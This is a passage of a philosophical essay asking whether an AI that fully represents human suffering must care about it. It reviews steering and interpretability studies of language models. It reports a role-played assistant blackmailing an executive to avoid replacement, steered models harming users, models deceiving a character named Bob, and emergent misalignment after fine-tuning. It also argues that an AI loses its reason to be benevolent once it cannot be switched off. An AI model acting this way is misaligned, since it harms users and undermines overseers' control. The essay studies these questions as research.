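The factory example assumes that the agent's model of the world is separate from its goal. Someone on Hare's side could object that the example's conclusion depends entirely on this assumption. People didn't evolve that way, and if they predict each other with the same machinery they use to make their own decisions, modeling another's pain might directly affect what they choose.

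Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) describes how this might work in people. Sotala didn't care about the ball-jointed dolls that a friend collected, but he liked the thought of her having them, because his mental simulation of her enjoyed them. He thinks that people constantly run such simulations to get along with others. When two people pick up a table, each takes the nearer end without discussing it, because each can tell what the other would prefer. On his hypothesis, love and kindness then need only one more component, which makes a person value what the simulated person wants.

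If Sotala is right, an AI that simulates people well enough to follow their instructions already has most of what it needs to care about them. But it still needs an extra component, which would come automatically with fully representing their suffering if the entailment claim is true. In another of Sotala's examples, a despot and a servant hate each other. To avoid punishment, the servant has to simulate what the despot wants, and the despot has to simulate the servant to know what he will do, but neither has to care about the other.

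In the factory example, the missing component is *w*. An AI that models the workers may need only a small change to value what they want, but somebody or something still has to make that change. Having a concept doesn't make it easy to give an AI the corresponding goal. One comment on Sotala's post observed that an advanced AI would also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", and that one could just as easily say its makers need only add a component that values that.

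Another commenter thought that an agent might automatically come to care if its thoughts felt good or bad to it, it made choices based on how its thoughts about the future felt, and it used the same hardware to represent a paper cut on its own finger and one on somebody else's.

The factory agent could be built in this way, with a mechanical arm and a planner that scores each plan by how bad its imagined results seem. Imagining its own arm in the press lowers a plan's score by 10. Imagining a worker's arm there uses some of the same parts and lowers the score by 2. Plan A now scores 98, so the agent picks plan B, which scores 99, although nobody wrote a term for suffering into its goal. It behaves as if *w* were 0.04. In this agent, a better representation leads to more concern, since a vaguer picture of the worker might have lowered the score by only 0.5, leaving plan A ahead by 99.5 to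 99.

That is the best case for applying Hare's claim to machines, but it depends on the design and may not last. If the makers reward the agent only for units during training, it loses a unit of reward each time it chooses plan B, and training will tend to weaken the connection between the worker's arm and its own. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution kept a similar connection in people because sympathy was advantageous among relatives and allies.

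Sotala himself points out that people rely heavily on being built alike when they simulate each other, but that large language models sometimes simulate people decently despite having a very different architecture. This suggests that an AI can simulate a person well without sharing the features that would make the simulation move it. He also warns that an AI might care only about the preferences of one person or a small group.

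### A sufferer inside the machine

A sufficiently detailed model of a person in pain might itself be in pain. In a comment on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, Kawoomba argued that a powerful paperclip maximizer could contain a part that works just like the person it is predicting. If the person suffers because of how his mind works, so does that part. People say that a person is in pain even though only some of the brain produces the pain, so Kawoomba concluded, partly in jest, that one could also say the whole maximizer is in pain.

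The machine would then contain a state that includes a wish for relief. But as another commenter replied, the machine will act as though it doesn't care unless the simulated person has access to the machine's planning or its motors. A machine can contain a simulated person's wish for relief without having that wish itself.

Atiq argued that nothing in an aversion identifies whose it is. That may be true, but it matters whether the aversion is connected to action. Ruth's aversion to her own headache can lead her to get medicine, whereas the simulated Tom can't turn down the volume.

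This makes full representation look rather different from what Hare had in mind. An agent that predicts the factory's workers by simulating them in this much detail could add 50 units of suffering to the 50 it causes the workers, and if *w* is zero it will still pick plan A. In that case the workers and their copies would be better off if the agent had a cruder model.

### Hare's argument applied to the machine

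Hare's own argument didn't rely on feelings spreading from one part of the mind to another. The factory agent can complete its first step, because it can predict that anything with Tom's body and mind would want the music off.

It is much less clear that the agent has the self-concern the next step requires. It will usually protect itself, since a broken agent makes no units, but it would let someone melt it down if that produced one more unit. When it considers the case in which it is Tom, it still prefers whatever would produce the most units in that case, and Tom's relief matters only if it affects production. Hare thought that calling someone "I" already expresses concern for that person. But an agent can keep track of itself by serial number, which is the purely descriptive "I" that Rønnow-Rasmussen and Persson thought possible.

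The agent's makers could give it self-concern, for example by making it avoid damage for its own sake. It might then come to want, with strength 6, that the music stop in the case where it is Tom. But it isn't Tom, and the no-conflict problem is the same for a machine as it is for Ruth. To extend that preference to the actual case, where Tom is someone else, the agent would have to make a moral judgement and apply it to both cases.

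Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that it could also reconsider its goals, as people do, and so see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung replies that it might be able to change its goal but have no motive to do so. An agent that wants only paperclips judges a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and adopting a moral goal would normally mean fewer.

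The mathematician Olle Häggström describes an argument that avoids this reply. If there are objective moral truths, and people can know them, a superintelligence will know them too. If moral internalism is also true, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, so the superintelligence will be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism.

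Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, the internalist concludes that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Either it didn't mean what it said, or it used "wrong" in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. Dung remarks that this is no comfort. Hare's principle about knowledge is no comfort either. If a machine predicts Tom's every groan and isn't moved, Hare can deny that it fully knows what Tom is going through, but that doesn't change what the machine will do.

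The paperclip maximizer is in effect an amoralist, and Hare's remaining argument against the amoralist was that amoralism is imprudent. That argument applies even less well to machines than to people. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argued that unless its makers deliberately arrange for it, a highly intelligent AI is unlikely to be benevolent, whether for practical advantage, from a lasting kindly disposition, or out of concern for human welfare for its own sake. The practical advantages of benevolence depend on what others can do in return. A weak machine has reason to keep people friendly, as Ruth has reason not to annoy her landlord, but it loses that reason once nobody can switch it off.

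### What a machine has to want in order to learn

The connection between understanding and caring might still come from how machines learn. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of the world may depend on learning to respond to its other features, and vice versa. He cites psychopaths, whose indifference is associated with certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, removing a highly capable system's sensitivity to ethical features could seriously damage its other abilities.

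Dung thinks that such sensitivity could still be mere skill in moral reasoning. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He sees some evidence against such a need in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to maximize a reward its makers specify. Researchers can train large and sophisticated models to maximize almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Some systems have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles with great skill.

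But a video game is a narrow test, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on. He is also unsure how far his argument extends to systems trained in other ways, since their final goals are harder to identify. If no machine could learn to predict the behavior of people in pain without becoming averse to pain itself, that would limit the orthogonality thesis, however "know" is defined.

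## What experiments on language models show

Large language models are a natural place to look for a machine that can predict what people in pain will do without minding their pain. They learn to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, much of it about suffering. To predict what someone with a migraine will say next, it helps to represent the migraine in some way. Researchers can look for that representation, strengthen it and see whether the model chooses differently, without deciding whether the model feels anything.

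A change in what the model does isn't enough to show that it prefers Tom's pain to stop. For example, strengthening its representation of his pain might only make it write "I'm so sorry to hear that". It would be better evidence if the model gave up something it otherwise pursues in order to relieve him, in many different situations.

### Finding a direction and pushing on it

As a model reads, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for passages about pain and subtract the average for similar passages without it. The result is a direction that stands for pain, and the further the activations for a new passage lie along it, the more strongly the model represents pain there. To test what this representation does, researchers use a technique called steering, in which they add a multiple of the direction to the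 activations while the model is working to strengthen the representation, or subtract one to weaken it. Measuring activations along a direction shows only that the model contains some information, but steering can show that the information affects what the model does, provided that random directions of the same size don't have the same effect.

### Reading a user's distress

Models represent people's emotions at least well enough for a simple classifier to identify them. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-3B descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions, such as "lonely" or "furious". A simple classifier that read the activations in a middle layer picked the right emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words in the descriptions was right 54.6% of the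 time, so much of the information was available from the words alone.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and used the stories to find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. They then showed it a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants more. When they raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers. The user wasn't afraid, so the model can't have simply picked up the feeling expressed in the message.

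Bollepally and colleagues also compared the emotion in users' messages with the emotion in Llama's replies. The average similarity to the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies, and it fell most for anger and fury. They describe the emotion as only partly preserved. But a helpful reply to a furious person usually isn't furious, so a considerate model and an indifferent one could both produce this drop. They didn't steer the model, so their results don't show what effect its representation of the user's emotion has.

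### Desperation and blackmail

In one steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and rated each activity by its wins and losses, as chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. These representations clearly affect choices, but in this experiment they changed how attractive an activity was to the model, and none of them represented another person's suffering.

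In a second experiment, an earlier version of the model played Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers slightly strengthened the "desperate" direction, and fell to zero when they weakened it by the same amount.

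In a similar test, the "desperate" direction became much more active when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair private. Yet when researchers strengthen this direction, the model becomes more likely to exploit Kyle. Sofroniew's team found that Claude represents the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along nearly unrelated directions, and that directions built from stories, like the "desperate" one, are closer to those for the present speaker. Strengthening "desperate" therefore probably makes Alex act like a desperate character rather than giving it a fuller grasp of Kyle's situation.

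In another test, strengthening the "loving" direction made Claude's answer warmer in tone but probably worse for the user. The user believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained how people notice coincidences and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" direction strengthened, it told the user not to fear their gift.

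Experiments that score how empathetic a reply sounds have a similar problem, because the scores can't show whether a model would give anything up to help. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, for example, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for different parts of supportive empathy, such as reacting emotionally and exploring what the other person feels. The scores shifted consistently, though strengthening one part also changed the others.

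These states may also not last long enough to be preferences. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations affect its output without reorganizing its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. Sofroniew's team likewise found that the directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting state of the assistant. A wish for Tom's relief that vanished whenever Ruth changed the subject would be an odd sort of preference. But a language model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it might act consistently without keeping the same state active throughout.

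### A pain direction that ignores the user's pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for pain specifically. They built directions by contrasting passages about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with passages about fear, other negative emotions and harmless bodily sensations. They found a pain direction in all 25 models they examined.

The pain direction responded to conversations in which somebody insulted, rejected or deceived the model, but not to a user's suffering. On a scale where the average conversation scores 0, harm aimed at the model scored +0.43, neutral conversations −0.35 and users' suffering −0.60. Users' physical pain, including migraines, scored −1.43, lower than casual chat. Scores on the directions for fear and negative emotion did rise when users suffered, so the models represented that something was wrong. Tagliabue and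 colleagues note that the pain direction may represent the pain of whoever is about to speak, and in these conversations that was always the model.

They then strengthened the direction in three Qwen models, which they had trained to stop replying that an AI feels no pain, while the models chose between two buttons. Without this steering, the two larger models almost never chose a harmful button, such as one that would give the user a painful zap. With it, they chose each harmful button in 25 to 71% of their first choices when the button was also said to relieve the model's pain. When the choice was between deleting photos of the user's children and deleting the user's spam, the middle-sized model deleted the photos 94% of the time, compared with 19% when random directions were strengthened instead and 0% without steering.

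Steering seems to have drawn the model to the harmful button whatever the question was, and Tagliabue and colleagues don't claim that the model preferred harm. When they asked the same model which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button both times in 52% of cases. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

Steering also didn't make the model try to end its own supposed pain. When a button offered relief with no drawback and the alternative did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. The direction represents pain in many ways, but strengthening it doesn't increase the model's preference for relief. This somewhat resembles pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it. The experiment shows that strengthening a model's representation of pain need not make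 the model kinder. It doesn't show what would happen if a model represented a user's pain more fully, because this direction doesn't represent the user's pain.

### Empathy in action

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) comes closer to testing a preference. It defines "empathy in action" as a willingness to interrupt a task to meet someone's need, even if this harms the task. In one of its scenarios, the model is collecting coins when it sees someone being harassed.

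Cadile used 50 pairs of texts to find directions for empathy in the activations of three small models. In each pair, one text put human wellbeing first and the other put efficiency first. The directions separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but strengthening or weakening them to steer the models' behavior was less reliable. Steering succeeded about 65% of the time in Qwen and 62% in Phi-3. In Dolphin, a model without safety training, strengthening the direction worked over 90% of the time, but weakening it produced empty or repetitive text.

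The coins example helps separate knowledge from concern. When Cadile strengthened the direction, Qwen wrote that it would step in to support the victim. When he weakened it, Qwen still mentioned the harassment but gave it less importance, writing, "my priority remains task completion."

But the direction came from texts that two other language models wrote under instructions to put either wellbeing or efficiency first, so it represents something like a priority rather than suffering. In the factory example, it would be closer to *w*, the weight on suffering, than to the estimate of how much the workers suffer. Steering a model along this direction can make it more helpful, but that doesn't show that representing suffering would. The evidence is also limited, with 15 pairs for testing detection and only 12 responses for checking whether the direction matched people's ratings of empathy. All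 12 scored below zero along the direction, which led Cadile to suggest that the direction measures how little a response focuses on the task.

### Treating Bob like oneself

Hare asked Ruth to think about Tom's situation as though it were her own. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained models to do something loosely similar. They paired sentences such as "You intend to steal the vase" with "Bob intends to steal the vase", and adjusted the models so that the two sentences produced more similar activations. In each pair, the models also had to suggest a room, either to themselves or to Bob.

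They then tested whether the models would deceive Bob, a burglar. The model and Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Before the training, Mistral, the smallest of the three models, pointed him to the wrong room 73.6% of the time, and the two larger models always did. Asking them to be honest made almost no difference. After the training, Mistral misled him about 17% of the time, and the larger models about 9% and 3%. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When he had seen an object in a different place than they had, two of them always said correctly where he thought it was, and the third did so 95% of the time.

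Carauleanu and colleagues measured deception, not concern for suffering. A model that treats Bob's question like its own may send him to the valuable object simply because it would go there itself. The effect of the training also didn't always carry over to other scenarios. In a treasure hunt, both larger models stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him almost every time.

Researchers could use the same method with "You have a migraine" and "Bob has a migraine", then see what the model would give up to relieve Bob. But the overlap could only extend the model's concern for itself, if it has any, to Bob. If the model doesn't mind having a migraine, treating Bob's migraine like its own won't lead it to help him.

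In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used reinforcement learning to train simpler agents that do have something to lose, because each must maintain its own internal condition. Some agents could observe their partner's condition, while others had their own condition linked to it, so that a partner's distress made them worse off. In three simple environments, agents helped only when the two conditions were linked. But observation gave agents only a reading of their partner's condition, which falls well short of knowing what distress is like. The linked agents also improved their own condition by helping, as Ruth would if she turned the music off to relieve her own distress.

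### Models that come to endorse harm

The most direct challenge to Hare would be a model that learns to favour harm while its knowledge of suffering stays the same. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, is a promising place to look for such a model.

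*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later experiment of this kind with Llama-3.3-70B. Further training on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered it with an honesty direction from the original model, using two methods. One raised the honesty score to 79.4% and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2%, and the other brought them to 74.6% and 20.8%. The researchers conclude that the further training hadn't changed which direction represented honesty.

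So at least one morally important representation, that of honesty, survived the training. These measurements don't show whether the model's knowledge of what hurts people stayed the same. That knowledge plausibly survived, since a model that no longer knew what was harmful would give harmful advice only by accident. But this is an inference, and giving harmful advice deliberately requires only a rough idea of harm. The model might still have become worse at judging how much people would suffer.

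Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the bad behaviour partly depends on what was already in the model. But activations carry many kinds of information, so the finding doesn't show that the model's knowledge of harm stayed the same.

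To measure this, researchers could ask a model to predict sufferers' own pain ratings, as in the test for people, before and after the narrow training. If it predicted them equally well after training but now recommended causing the pain, that would be strong evidence that a model can know how much something hurts without preferring that it stop. *The Pain Axis* includes a similar check of general knowledge. The middle-sized Qwen model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with steering and 137 without it. Those questions didn't test whether it still understood what losing the photos would mean to the user.

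### Considerate by training

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because companies train their models to be helpful and to avoid harm. If a model comforts a user with a migraine, this supports Hare only if representing the migraine is enough by itself to make the model do so. The model may instead offer comfort because its makers rewarded comforting replies, or because training taught it to respond to that representation with comfort.

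In Sofroniew's results, the "loving" direction became more active just before Claude's reply in all eight test conversations with mismatched emotions. One conversation was about losing a job after fifteen years, and another was about 3,000-year-old honey that was still edible. Claude therefore seems to prepare a warm reply whether or not anyone is suffering.

In the same study, Claude had similar emotion activations and preferences overall to its base model, which had learned from text but hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. But Claude was less willing to do harmful or unsafe tasks, which suggests that at least some of its reluctance came from the later training. The emotion activations may also have differed on those tasks, so this result doesn't establish that the same representation can occur with different preferences.

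Using base models doesn't remove the problem, because they learn from human writing, in which people often respond to suffering with sympathy. A model trained on many such exchanges can continue the pattern without any preference about the sufferer. For example, when a user told Claude's base model that they had stopped talking to most people, it expressed concern about their isolation. The same problem applies to Dolphin, which has no safety training but also learned from human writing.

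### An experiment with three copies

Researchers could separate the effect of representing suffering from the effect of training by giving the same model three different goals.

1. They take a base model and build a direction for another person's suffering. They use pairs of passages that describe the same injury, one in which the injured person suffers and one in which an anaesthetic prevents it. No passage mentions anyone helping.
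2. They make three copies and train each to choose between plans for a factory. They reward the first for units produced minus the workers' suffering, the second for units alone, and the third for units plus suffering. All three also learn to predict how workers would rate their pain.
3. They test these predictions in new situations and continue only if the copies do equally well.
4. They strengthen the direction while each copy chooses between plans in a new setting, such as a farm. They check that its estimates of other people's pain go up, and compare the results with those from random directions of the same size.

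These rewards give the considerate copy a positive *w*, the indifferent copy a *w* of zero and the cruel copy a negative *w*. If the representation only supplies an estimate of suffering, steering should make the considerate copy more protective, leave the indifferent one unchanged and make the cruel one crueller. If representing suffering itself produces a preference for relieving it, steering should make the indifferent copy start to spare people and the cruel one less cruel.

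A defender of Hare could fairly object that rewarding the second copy for units alone teaches it to ignore any such pull. If the copy stayed indifferent, the result would show that a model can predict suffering accurately without caring about it, but not that caring never develops naturally. If all three copies moved towards relief, a critic could say they had learned this from human stories.

A second experiment could address both objections. Researchers would train small models from scratch on texts about invented creatures, their injuries and what they do to escape them. Nobody in these texts would help anybody else. Researchers would train a comparison group of models on similar texts in which the creatures change colour instead, which they don't mind, and these changes would be just as hard to predict as the injuries. Both groups would then choose between plans that produce equal numbers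 of units, so sparing the creatures would not reduce output, and no reward would favour either plan.

If the first group avoided injuring the creatures much more than the second group avoided changing their colour, learning to represent the injuries would have produced something like a preference. The creatures' aversion to injury would have carried over into the models' choices, which is close to what Hare described. The researchers could then increase the number of units the models lose by avoiding an injury, to see how many they would give up. If the first group chose at random while predicting perfectly how hard each creature would struggle to escape, considerate behaviour would have to come from something besides the ability to predict suffering. A defender of the entailment could still say that these models never represented what the injuries were like.
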